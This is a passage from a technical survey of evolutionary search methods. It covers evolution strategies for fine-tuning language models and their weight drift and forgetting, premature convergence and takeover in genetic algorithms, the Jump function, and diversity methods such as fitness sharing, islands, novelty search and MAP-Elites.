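of the improvement that a step along the exact gradient would bring. With n = 30, that is 23% if r is 100, but 0.000003% if r is a billion. The search doesn't need to know which hundred directions matter, because its movement in the others has no effect.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that fine-tuning in a space of few dimensions can work as well as adjusting all the weights. This shows that a few directions are enough to reach a good model, but an evolution strategy moves in every direction, so it also needs movement in the other directions to be harmless. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this stronger claim. It argues that the fitness landscape curves appreciably in only a few directions during fine-tuning, which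 is why about 30 perturbations suffice.

Hoy and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how far the weights drift. If nearly all directions are flat, the weights should follow a random walk, and their expected squared distance from the start after T steps should be α²Td/n, where α is the step size. For Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion weights, α = 0.00075 and n = 30, the formula predicts a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps and 173.7 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO, trained on the same tasks, moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8.

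The match rules out strong curvature in most directions, but not weak curvature. When an update is almost entirely noise, slight curvature takes far more than 400 steps to slow the drift noticeably, yet across billions of directions it could still add up to real damage. Another of their experiments tests for this damage more directly. They averaged the weights of the evolved model and the GRPO model in various proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy anywhere between the two. Since the two models differ by almost the entire sideways drift, that drift must do little harm on the tasks they were trained for.

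Perturbed models can be worse than the model they came from. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful unit during fine-tuning, and argues that the method can improve a model even when the perturbations do not. Averaging the perturbations makes this possible. In the experiments on Qwen3-4B, the step size was half of σ and each update averaged 30 perturbations, so the squared length of the irrelevant movement in an update was about 1/120 of that in a single perturbation. Harm from curvature grows with squared distance, so the update causes about 1/120 of the harm, while the useful components of the perturbations reinforce one another.

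Good candidates may also be common near a trained language model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly perturbed the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the share of perturbations that improved performance rose with model size. Such perturbations were extremely rare around an untrained network. They then drew perturbations independently, kept the best 50 and had those models vote on each answer. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy at the same training compute. Voting requires running 50 models for each answer, and some of the gain came from better formatting. Even so, the result suggests that much of an evolution strategy's apparent success on these models is due to pretraining.

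### Populations of a million

Training a language model from scratch seems to need large populations, which are awkward to run because graphics processors are efficient when many inputs share the same weights, and every candidate has different ones. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds the perturbation of each weight matrix by multiplying two much thinner random matrices, which can be as thin as a single column. With single columns, perturbing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All candidates can share the computationally heavy multiplication by the unperturbed matrix, and each then adds a correction that takes little computation. With large populations, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights.

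Each perturbation can reach only a tiny part of the space, but the sum of the perturbations over a large population is not restricted this way. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that restricting each perturbation adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096, if fitness is close to linear near the current weights.

Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a small language model from scratch, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The model stored its weights as 8-bit integers, which backpropagation handles poorly. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones, and the largest reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. But the evolved model needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The experiment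 therefore supports using evolution only where data is scarce and computing power is plentiful, or where backpropagation can't be used.

The fine-tuning experiments mostly used RWKV-7, a language model whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, which leaves room to run more candidates at once. On Countdown, the version with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, using the same GPU for the same time. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel, against 64 for GRPO. With EGGROLL, a version with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO needed too much memory to be compared there. On Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, the two methods performed about equally well, so some of EGGROLL's advantage on RWKV-7 is probably due to the architecture.

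### Replications and equal compute

A replication casts doubt on the large gap that Qiu and colleagues reported. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same evolution code but a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, usually by no more than three or four points.

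The two studies disagree mainly about GRPO. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues report a Countdown accuracy of 37.3% with evolution and 14.8% with GRPO, whereas Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% and 56.4%. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, evolution scored 16.8% in the original study and 15.2% in the replication, but GRPO scored 14.5% in the original and 37.6% in the replication. Differences in how the studies scored answers may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the original experiments most likely compared evolution with a weak version of GRPO.

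On Qwen3-4B, Hoy and colleagues found that evolution beat GRPO on three of four tasks after 100 steps and on all four after 300. However, they estimate that the 100-step runs used 3.7 times as much compute as GRPO, and the 300-step runs 11 times as much. When researchers do match resources, the comparison depends on which resource they match. Qiu and colleagues matched training samples, Sarkar and colleagues matched hardware and time, and Gan and Isola matched arithmetic operations during training. None of these studies establishes that evolution strategies generally learn more than a well-tuned policy-gradient method with the same resources.

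Evolution strategies have a clearer advantage in memory, because they don't store what backpropagation needs. *DART-ES* (2026) reports that its variant used 21% to 51% less memory per GPU than GRPO and took 15% to 50% less time per step. Shorter steps save time overall only if the method doesn't need many more of them. Newer variants may be even more efficient. Kaya and Hashemi score each perturbation once, while EGGROLL scores it in both directions. Given equal time, their version did significantly better in eleven of fourteen fine-tuning settings and significantly worse in none.

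### What the tuned models forget

Drift that is harmless on the trained task can still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights roughly a thousand times as far as GRPO had. This fits the random-walk formula, in which drift continues for as long as the search runs, even after the model stops learning.

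Qiu and colleagues had reached a conclusion more favourable to evolution. When they rewarded a model for short answers, evolution changed its output probabilities less than GRPO did at similar levels of reward. Hoy and colleagues also found that evolution caused a slightly smaller change on Countdown after training on that task. But as they trained the model on further tasks, evolution tended to cause larger changes than GRPO on tasks outside the current training, although the size of this effect varied greatly between runs.

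Evolution and GRPO lowered scores on different tests. Training Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution and raised it to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

The drift formula implies some ways to reduce drift. Doubling the population halves the squared drift per step but doubles the number of evaluations. Smaller steps also reduce drift but slow learning. The simplest option is to stop earlier. Hoy and colleagues avoided the sharpest losses on Qwen3-4B by cutting training from 300 steps per task to 100. That wasn't enough for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. In a single run at 100 steps per task, its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% while evolution trained it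 on the other three tasks, whereas with GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

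## Why do populations converge too early?

A population converges when nearly all its candidates become alike. A search that breeds new candidates from existing ones depends on the differences among them, and selection uses those differences up. An evolution strategy instead draws fresh random perturbations at every step, so it always has new variation. Successful searches also converge, because there is no benefit in keeping worse candidates once the best solution has been found. Convergence is premature when the population loses its variety before it contains a good solution. Nobody can tell successful convergence from premature convergence by looking at the population alone, because the difference depends on whether a better solution exists elsewhere.

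### Measuring convergence

Kenneth De Jong suggested in 1975 that a gene, meaning one position in the genotype, has converged when 95% of the population have the same value at that position. In a population of 100, up to five candidates can still carry a different value, and selection can spread it again if it proves useful. Once the last carrier disappears, only mutation can bring the value back.

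Other measures of diversity compare whole genotypes. One is the average Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two strings differ, averaged over all pairs in the population. In the earlier example of four five-digit strings, this average is 2.8 for the parents and 2.7 for their children. Under the alternative rule that keeps the best four of parents and children, it would drop to 1.7 in one generation, and all four strings would match in two of the five positions.

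Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016) instead track the size of the largest group of identical candidates in *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity*. That size is the same whether the two halves of a population differ in one digit or fifty, although crossover has far more to recombine in the second case.

### Takeover

Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 is fitter than the rest, and there is no crossover or mutation. To fill each place in the next generation, a binary tournament draws two candidates at random and copies the fitter one. A place goes to another type only if both draws miss the best type. If p is the best type's current share, its expected share in the next generation is therefore

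p′ = 1 − (1 − p)².

Each generation squares the combined share of the other types. The best type therefore grows from 1% of the population to 47.4% after six generations and 99.4% after nine.

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, introduced the takeover time, which is the number of generations that selection alone needs to fill all but one place with copies of the best candidate. For tournaments of s candidates in a population of n, it is approximately

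(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

A population of 100 converges in 8.8 generations with tournaments of two and 4.4 with tournaments of four. Increasing the population to a million adds only about 15 generations with tournaments of two, for a total of about 24.

Tournament selection depends only on which candidate is fitter, so a tiny advantage spreads as fast as a huge one. With roulette-wheel selection, the speed depends on the fitness values themselves. If these are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the best candidate takes about 460 generations to take over a population of 100, because the top few candidates have nearly equal chances of being selected. Whitley's Genitor method makes one child at a time and always discards the worst candidate, so takeover can require only 2.3 generations' worth of children. Goldberg and Deb suspect that this is why Whitley had to try large populations and several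 populations at once.

Takeover does harm only if it finishes before the search finds something better. In a real run, crossover and mutation keep producing new candidates, and a better one can start its own takeover. Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover time as a rough guide to how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main source of new candidates. Justesen and colleagues' *Hero Academy* planner discarded half its population each generation, so the best candidate could spread about as fast as under binary tournaments. Each search ran for hundreds of times the takeover time, which probably helps explain why so few children led to a new outcome.

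### Genetic drift

The takeover formula assumes that each type gets its expected number of copies. A single best candidate among 100 gets two copies on average from binary tournaments, but there is a 13% chance that no tournament draws it and it is lost.

Chance removes variety even when all candidates are equally fit, a process called genetic drift. Suppose each of N children copies a randomly chosen parent. Any two children have a 1/N chance of copying the same parent, which makes them identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two different parents do. Variety can be measured as the chance that two candidates differ at a given position. Its expected value is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. A population of 100 loses half its variety in about 69 generations, and a population of 1,000 in about 693.

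Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured how long drift takes to make a population uniform. They gave every string the same fitness, switched off crossover and mutation, and ran roulette-wheel selection 100 times for each population size. With strings of 100 digits, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, or roughly twice the population size. They also tested a method that spins the wheel once and reads off as many evenly spaced pointers as there are strings in the population. This gives equally fit strings exactly one copy each, so no population became uniform within 100,000 generations.

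Enlarging a population delays convergence caused by drift much more than convergence caused by strong selection, because the time drift takes grows in proportion to population size, while takeover time under selection grows only with its logarithm. Weakening selection slows takeover but makes the outcome depend more on drift.

### Hitchhiking

Selection acts on whole candidates, so a poor gene can spread because it is in the same candidate as a good one. Researchers call this hitchhiking. In the five-digit example, the middle 1 disappeared even though it adds 4 to the number, because both children that had the first two 1s, which add 16 and 8, also had a 0 in the middle.

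More generally, Goldberg and Deb describe how genes with large effects converge first. Until they do, the differences they cause mask the effects of minor genes. By the time minor genes start to determine which candidates are selected, their better versions may have disappeared from the population.

Crossover can separate a poor gene from a good one, but the two may spread through the population together before it does. In a string of 100 digits, a single random cut has a 1 in 99 chance of falling between two particular neighbours. If the takeover lasts nine generations, a line of descent has only about a 9% chance of such a cut.

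Even when crossover separates genes freely, spreading a good gene reduces variety. Lengler and Offermann (2025), in *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover*, imagine that the only carrier of a good gene mates with every other candidate. Each child inherits the gene, takes every other digit from either parent at random, and replaces the parent that lacked the gene. Wherever two of the replaced parents differed, one of them also differed from the carrier, so crossover has a 50% chance of removing the difference. Spreading one good gene this way halves the variety, and spreading five in a row would leave about 3% if mutation added nothing. Lengler and Offermann call the scenario simplistic and leave testing it to future work.

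### Deceptive landscapes

On a deceptive landscape, improvements lead away from the best solution, so selection moves even a varied population in the wrong direction. Suppose a string of four binary digits scores 5 if it is 1111, and otherwise scores its number of 0s. From any string with at least two 0s, every improving flip turns a 1 into a 0, so a search that accepts only improving flips ends at 0000 with a score of 4. Average scores are also misleading, because strings that start with 0 average 2.5 and strings that start with 1 average 2.1, although the best string starts with 1.

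If a longer problem consists of ten such blocks, a random population of 100 will contain about six copies of 1111 in each block. Crossover could assemble the best string from these copies if it rarely cuts through a block and if drift and hitchhiking don't eliminate the copies first. Once a block is 0000 throughout the population, mutation has to flip all four digits at once to restore 1111. Goldberg and Deb note that the wait for such repairs grows exponentially with the number of genes involved.

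### The price of a jump

Theorists study this wait with a test problem called the Jump function. For a string of n digits, of which |x| are 1s, and a gap of size k, the fitness is

k + |x| if |x| ≤ n − k or |x| = n,

n − |x| otherwise.

With n = 100 and k = 4, fitness rises steadily to 100 for strings with 96 ones. It drops to 3, 2 and 1 for strings with 97, 98 and 99 ones, and the string with 100 ones scores 104. The strings with 96 ones form a plateau of about 3.9 million local optima. Once the whole population is on the plateau, selection rejects every child with 97 to 99 ones.

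Standard mutation flips each digit with probability 1/n. To escape the plateau, it has to flip the four 0s and leave the other 96 digits alone, which has probability 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁹⁶, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁹. This takes 2.6 × 10⁸ tries on average, or three days at a thousand evaluations per second. Each additional digit in the gap multiplies the wait by 99, so a gap of five digits would take about 300 days.

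Crossover can be much faster, depending on how different the parents are. Uniform crossover takes each digit from either parent with equal probability. If only one parent has a 0 at a position, the child gets a 1 there half the time, but if both do, mutation must supply the 1. The table gives the average number of tries needed when crossover is followed by standard mutation, for two parents on the plateau.

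| Zeros in the same position in both parents | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 4 (identical parents) | 262 million |
| 3 | 10.4 million |
| 2 | 412,000 |
| 1 | 16,300 |
| 0 | 645 |

Two strings drawn at random from the plateau have no zeros in common about 85% of the time. A diverse population would escape the plateau in under a thousand tries. However, candidates are usually closely related just after a takeover, so escaping that quickly depends on whether the population diversifies again once it reaches the plateau.

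### What theory proves about crossover

In 2002, Jansen and Wegener gave the first proof that crossover helps on Jump, but the proof covers only searches that rarely use it. In the example above, crossover would have to produce fewer than one child in 400. They needed this restriction because they couldn't rule out that frequent crossover destroys variety.

Dang and colleagues analysed a search that uses crossover for every child, with no special steps to preserve variety. They proved that its expected time grows no faster than nᵏ⁻¹ log n, compared with nᵏ for mutation alone. This speedup is similar to the difference between the first and second rows of the table. They also showed that crossover followed by mutation can quickly turn a few different strings into many.

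Experiments suggest the true time is much shorter than this bound. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4ᵏ/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jumpₖ*, proved a much shorter time for a search that makes several children from each crossover and considers only the fittest. If the population is large enough and crossover isn't too frequent, the population spreads over the plateau almost as widely as possible. A constant fraction of crossovers then pair parents with no zeros in common, and the time for the jump itself grows with 4ᵏ instead of a power of n.

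*Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) proves a bound of order k4ᵏn log n for a search that regularly mates its most distant candidates. Mutation increases the greatest distance in the population, and crossover creates more pairs at that distance, so the increase is less likely to be lost. For the plain algorithm with frequent crossover, the best bound the paper cites grows as nᵏ⁻¹.

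Crossover looks better on Jump than it would on most problems. As Lengler and Offermann point out, the search ends with the successful crossover, so it doesn't matter how much variety that crossover uses up. Most practical problems instead need many improvements in a row.

### Larger mutations

A search can also shorten the wait by raising its mutation rate. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) showed that the best rate for Jump is about k/n, where k is the size of the gap and n is the number of digits. With 100 digits and a gap of four, raising the rate from 1% to 4% cuts the average wait from 262 million tries to 20 million. But the search then climbs more slowly, because only 7% of children differ from their parent in exactly one digit, compared with 37% at a rate of 1%.

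The best rate also depends on the size of the gap, which nobody knows in advance. Doerr and colleagues proved that even a small percentage error in the rate slows the search by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap. They therefore drew a new rate for each child from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most rates are low but high ones are not very rare. For a gap of eight, this method was at least 2,000 times faster than standard mutation at every string length they tested, from 20 to 150 digits. For a fixed gap, the wait still grows as nᵏ.

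### Why lost variety is harder to recover in a large space

Suppose two digits help only when both are 1, and both 1s have disappeared from the population. With 100 digits and an average of one flip per child, mutation restores the pair about once in 27,000 tries. With 10,000 digits, it takes about 270 million tries, roughly as many as the four-digit jump in the 100-digit string.

Large action spaces add a further difficulty because each position can hold many values. In the *Hero Academy* planner, mutation returned a particular action to a particular position only about once in 3,000 children. The planner still had time to try every one-action change to a converged turn about 60 times, so it probably got stuck because the better turns required changing several actions at once.

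Mutation also sustains less variety, relative to the size of the space, when genotypes are long. Lengler, Opris and Sudholt (2023), in *Analysing Equilibrium States for Population Diversity*, studied searches that replace one candidate at a time when all candidates are equally fit. With a population of μ and one expected flip per child, the average distance between two candidates settles at

(μ − 1)n / (2(μ − 1) + n).

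For a population of 100, that is a difference of 33 digits out of 100 but only 97 out of 10,000, whereas random strings differ in half their digits. Selection probably lowers these figures further. The usual forms of crossover only rearrange existing digits, so they don't change the figures.

Populations can also regain variety more slowly than they lose it. Lengler and colleagues proved that, ignoring constant factors, a population with more variety than this level falls close to it within about μ² ln n children, while one with less may need n ln n children to rise close to it. For a population of μ = 10 and strings of n = 10,000 digits, the bound for recovery is about 100 times the bound for loss.

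### Telling convergence from slow progress

Standard mutation can turn any string into any other in a single step, so a search will eventually escape any local optimum, but this may take longer than the budget allows. A jump needs 262 million tries on average. During that time the best fitness stays flat, and the fitness curve doesn't show whether an improvement is still possible.

A flat curve can also have other causes. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes mutation stall, in which the mutation rate is so high that it destroys good genes and progress levels off. Measuring variety helps distinguish this from premature convergence, because a stalled population can still be varied. But variety doesn't guarantee progress. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) reports that, in tests on a function of 200 variables, differential evolution, which builds new candidates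 from the differences between existing ones, kept the most variety of four algorithms but improved little late in the run. Genetic variety may also have no effect on behaviour, as with variety in the 17 table entries that never influence the agent's route in the grid example.

In searches over real numbers, step size is another clue to premature convergence. *Convergence Analysis of Evolution Strategies for Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) analyses a strategy that converges too early because its steps shrink faster than the distance to the best solution. If the steps become tiny while fitness still improves in a consistent direction, the search is probably stopping too soon.

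Restarting from a new random population gives stronger evidence. If one run ends at a higher fitness than another, the lower run did not reach the best solution. If all runs end at the same fitness, they may have found the best solution or converged on the same local optimum, as most runs would on a deceptive landscape.

A search can also count its failures to decide when to try larger changes, which is called stagnation detection. Suppose it flips one digit of a 100-digit string at a time. If one of the 100 possible flips would improve the string, the search has a 99% chance of finding it within about 460 tries. If it flips two digits at a time and only one pair would help, it needs about 23,000 tries for the same chance, and with four digits at a time it needs about 18 million. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines this method with heavy-tailed mutation, so that the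 search sometimes makes larger changes before it has failed enough times to rule out smaller ones. With 10,000 digits instead of 100, ruling out a single improving pair with 99% confidence takes about 230 million tries.

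## What keeps a population diverse, and at what cost?

A search can keep its population diverse by limiting which candidates compete with one another or by rewarding candidates for being different. Both methods use evaluations on candidates that ordinary selection would have discarded. Whether this helps depends on why the population would otherwise converge.

### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing, which Goldberg and Richardson proposed in 1987, makes similar candidates split their fitness. The shared fitness of a candidate x is

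f′(x) = f(x) / Σ sh(d(x, y)),

where the sum runs over every candidate y in the population, including x itself, and d(x, y) is the distance between the two. A common sharing function is

sh(d) = max(0, 1 − d/σ),

which is 1 for identical candidates and falls to 0 at the sharing distance σ.

Suppose ten identical candidates have fitness 10, and a lone candidate far from them has fitness 4. Dividing each candidate's fitness by the size of its group gives each of the ten 10/10 = 1 and leaves the lone candidate at 4. The lone candidate's slice of the roulette wheel grows from 3.8% to 28.6%. A group of identical candidates gets the same total slice however many members it has, so the two groups settle at about 71% and 29% of the population. This keeps the fitter group from taking over. It also counters drift, because a group that shrinks by chance gets more copies per member in the next generation.

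Fitness sharing compares every pair of candidates, which requires about 500,000 distance calculations per generation in a population of 1,000. It also needs a suitable sharing radius, σ. Wong (2015), in *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization*, notes that the sharing function ties fitness to distance, although the two are supposed to be independent, so users have to adjust the function carefully.

### Crowding and clearing

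In deterministic crowding, a child competes only with its own parent and replaces it if the child is at least as fit. A very fit candidate can't push out unrelated ones, and no line of descent dies out by chance, so crowding prevents both takeover and drift. Without crossover, however, a population of ten is just ten separate hill climbs that split the budget, and each can still get stuck.

Clearing sets the fitness of every candidate in a neighbourhood to zero except the best one. Selection no longer distinguishes among the rest, so they drift at random and may cross a region of low fitness.

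*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys proofs about these methods on a problem called TwoMax. A string of n bits scores its number of 1s or its number of 0s, whichever is greater, so there is one peak at all 1s and another at all 0s. The search makes one child at a time by mutation and has to find both peaks. The table ignores constant factors, and μ is the population size.

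| Method | Population size | Expected time to find both peaks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | well below n/log n | at least nⁿ |
| No identical candidates | well below √n | at least nⁿ⁻¹ |
| No two candidates with equal fitness | any polynomial in n | exponential in n |
| Deterministic crowding | any polynomial in n | μn log n, but finds only one peak with probability up to 2¹⁻ᵘ, where u = μ |
| Fitness sharing | at least 3 | μn log n |
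| Clearing, one winner per neighbourhood | at least n²/4 | μn log n |

Banning duplicates hardly helps because the population fills up with near-copies. With 100 digits, there are 100 strings one flip away from the first peak, each scoring 99. Crowding with ten candidates has at least a 99.8% chance of finding both peaks. Clearing needs 2,500 candidates for its guarantee at this length, though fewer may be enough in practice.

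Fitness sharing works even if every candidate starts on the same hill. Once several candidates crowd around the peak, their shared fitness drops so far that the candidate lowest on the hill does better by moving away, back down the hill and eventually up the other side. But sharing can also discard the best solution. Sudholt describes a population of two that holds two copies of a peak and produces four more copies and two near-copies. The near-copies are slightly less crowded, so they get higher shared fitness and replace the original two copies.

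The proof for fitness sharing defines the distance between two solutions as the difference in their number of 1s, which is exactly what separates the two hills. Designers rarely know a real problem well enough to choose a distance measure that fits it so closely.

### Islands

Islands, which Mind Evolution also uses, are mostly separate subpopulations that exchange candidates through migration. Suppose ten islands of 100 candidates form a ring, and each sends a copy of its best candidate to the next island every 50 generations. A new best candidate needs nine exchanges to reach the last island, which takes at least 400 generations. In a single population of 1,000 with binary tournaments, its copies would take over in about 13 generations.

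Each island loses variety faster than one large population would, but different islands keep different genes by chance. A poor gene that spreads through one island by hitchhiking with good genes may also be absent from another.

Islands are especially useful when a search has to make several irreversible choices in a row. Suppose there are 20 choices and each goes wrong half the time. A single run gets them all right about once in a million attempts, and 100 independent runs have only about a 0.01% chance of even one success. If successful islands replace the stuck ones after each choice, 100 islands fail only if all of them go wrong at the same step. Sudholt and Lässig built a test problem on this principle and proved that islands typically solve it in polynomial time, while independent runs and a single population of moderate size typically need exponential time.

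The timing of migration matters. In another of their examples, a search builds a route through a network and has a 1/3 chance of taking a wrong turn that makes it far slower. If five islands evolve separately for long enough, the chance that all of them take the wrong turn is only 1 in 243. If they exchange candidates too often, the first island to reach the junction can spread its choice to the rest, and most of the benefit disappears. Users also have to choose the number and size of the islands, how they are connected and which candidates migrate.

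### Age layers and restarts

Age layers keep new candidates from competing with ones that have had much longer to improve. In Gregory Hornby's 2006 version, a candidate's age depends on how long ago its oldest ancestor entered the population. Candidates compete within layers that have age limits, and one that gets too old for its layer must win a place in the next. The search regularly refills the youngest layer with random candidates. The age limits stop old candidates from taking over the whole population, and the random newcomers can bring back genes that drift or hitchhiking removed. But the search must keep evaluating new candidates, most of which never reach the top layer.

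A restart replaces the whole population at once, so it works against convergence from any cause, provided a new run has a reasonable chance of finding a better solution. If one run in ten finds a good solution, 22 runs give a 90% chance of finding one. The odds can be much worse on a deceptive landscape. In the earlier problem with ten deceptive blocks of four digits, a search that accepts only improving flips solves a given block one time in eight, so it solves all ten about once in a billion runs.

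### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 to deal with deception. It stops rewarding progress towards the objective and rewards new behaviour instead. To compare behaviours, it uses a behaviour descriptor, which is a set of numbers that summarises what a candidate does. The search works as follows:

1. Run each candidate and record its descriptor.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past candidates. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them:

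ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, yᵢ).

3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Breed the most novel candidates and return to step 1. Stop when a candidate happens to achieve the objective.

Suppose the descriptor is the point in a corridor where a robot stops, and earlier robots stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. With k = 2, novelty is the mean distance to the two nearest earlier stopping points, so a robot that stops at 3.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5 and one that stops at 9 metres has a novelty of 5.5. The second robot is more likely to be selected as a parent, even if the goal is at 3.6 metres. The archive prevents the search from cycling through the same behaviours, because a behaviour still counts as familiar after the candidates that produced it have disappeared.

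### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot that had 400 time steps to reach a goal in a maze. A neural network controlled the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In one condition, fitness was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal. In another, the search rewarded novelty, with the robot's final position as the descriptor. A third assigned fitness at random. All three used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a network's connections and weights, with a population of 250 and up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

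The medium maze had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the robot had to move far away from the goal before it could reach it. Lehman and Stanley later removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. The table gives the number of successful runs.

| Maze | Fitness | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
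| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the fitness-based search. In the hard maze, distance to the goal was no more useful as a fitness measure than random numbers. NEAT already included a form of fitness sharing, so the failures show that protecting diversity isn't enough when selecting for fitness leads the search away from a solution.

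Novelty search succeeded in the closed maze partly because the walls limited where a robot could stop. Once robots had reached the nearby spots, only those that got around the obstacles could reach new ones, and one of these was eventually the goal. Without the outer walls, a robot could always stop somewhere new in the empty area without learning anything about the maze. The difference between five and two successes in 100 runs is not statistically significant.

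Novelty search doesn't select for reward, so it doesn't refine the solutions it finds. SERENE, the method in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (Paolo, 2022), therefore alternates between novelty search, which explores until it finds a reward, and local searches called emitters, which improve the candidates around that reward. It quickly found candidates with high rewards and still explored well.

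### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate it has found for each kind of behaviour. It is the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, a term for methods that look for many different candidates, each good of its kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the behaviour descriptors and divide the range of each into bins. Each combination of bins is one cell of the archive.
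2. Evaluate some random candidates and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, mutate its candidate, and measure the child's fitness and behaviour.
4. If the child's cell is empty or its occupant is less fit, put the child there. Return to step 3.

A candidate competes only with others in the same cell, so it can't displace candidates in other cells. Drift can't remove a cell's occupant either, because only a fitter candidate can replace it.

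A 20-digit version of the earlier deceptive string shows how this helps with deception. The string scores 21 if it is all 1s and otherwise scores its number of 0s. The descriptor is the number of 1s, so there are 21 cells. A string with nineteen 1s scores only 1, but it is kept because no string in its cell scores higher, and one more flip can turn it into the best string. If MAP-Elites starts from all 0s and flips one digit at a time, it finds the best string after about 1,100 children on average, compared with about a million random draws.

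Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on simulated soft robots, with body size and the share of bone as descriptors. With the same number of evaluations, it filled much more of the map than a conventional evolutionary search or one that also rewarded diversity. They called their data preliminary and warned against firm conclusions about the algorithm's performance.

Such a map is useful when conditions change. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used one to help a six-legged robot and a robotic arm recover from damage. When its usual behaviour stops working, a robot can try other good behaviours from the map instead of learning from scratch. It would not have these alternatives if the population had converged on the single best behaviour.

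### The cost of an archive

When fitness isn't deceptive, much of this effort is wasted. Suppose the fitness of the 20-digit string is its number of 1s. Starting from all 0s, a search that flips one random digit at a time and keeps improvements reaches the best string after about 72 children. MAP-Elites needs about 1,100 because it keeps returning to cells with weak candidates. Those cells would be worth visiting if the problem were deceptive, and designers usually don't know in advance whether it is.

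The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. Describing the gait of a six-legged robot by the share of time each leg touches the ground takes six descriptors, and ten bins for each make a million cells. Even if every child landed in a random cell, filling them all would take about 14 million evaluations. That is four hours at a thousand evaluations per second, but more than 1,600 years at one per hour. Many cells may be unreachable, which reduces the storage needed, but they aren't known before the search starts. Larger bins reduce the number of cells, but an archive limited to 1,000 cells would have only about three bins per descriptor.

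Novelty search doesn't need a grid, so it can handle longer descriptors. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, for a descriptor of 400 numbers, performance in the closed hard maze did not drop significantly. They also limited the archive to 250 past candidates, and all 40 runs still succeeded.

Archives need more storage and computation when policies have millions of weights. A policy with four million weights takes up 16 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a million of them need 16 terabytes. Finding these policies is even harder than storing them. A single random mutation of that many weights moves the policy almost entirely at right angles to the gradient, for the same reason that 30 perturbations give a poor estimate of a gradient in a billion dimensions. An evolution strategy could improve each policy more efficiently, but if each needs 100 updates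 of 30 evaluations, improving 10,000 policies takes 30 million evaluations. Using local search only where a reward has appeared, as Paolo does, avoids many of these evaluations.

Language models are another way to make useful changes to complicated candidates. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists Google's AlphaEvolve and Meta's search for adversarial prompts for Llama 3 among the recent uses of MAP-Elites.

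### Is a behaviour descriptor an objective in disguise?

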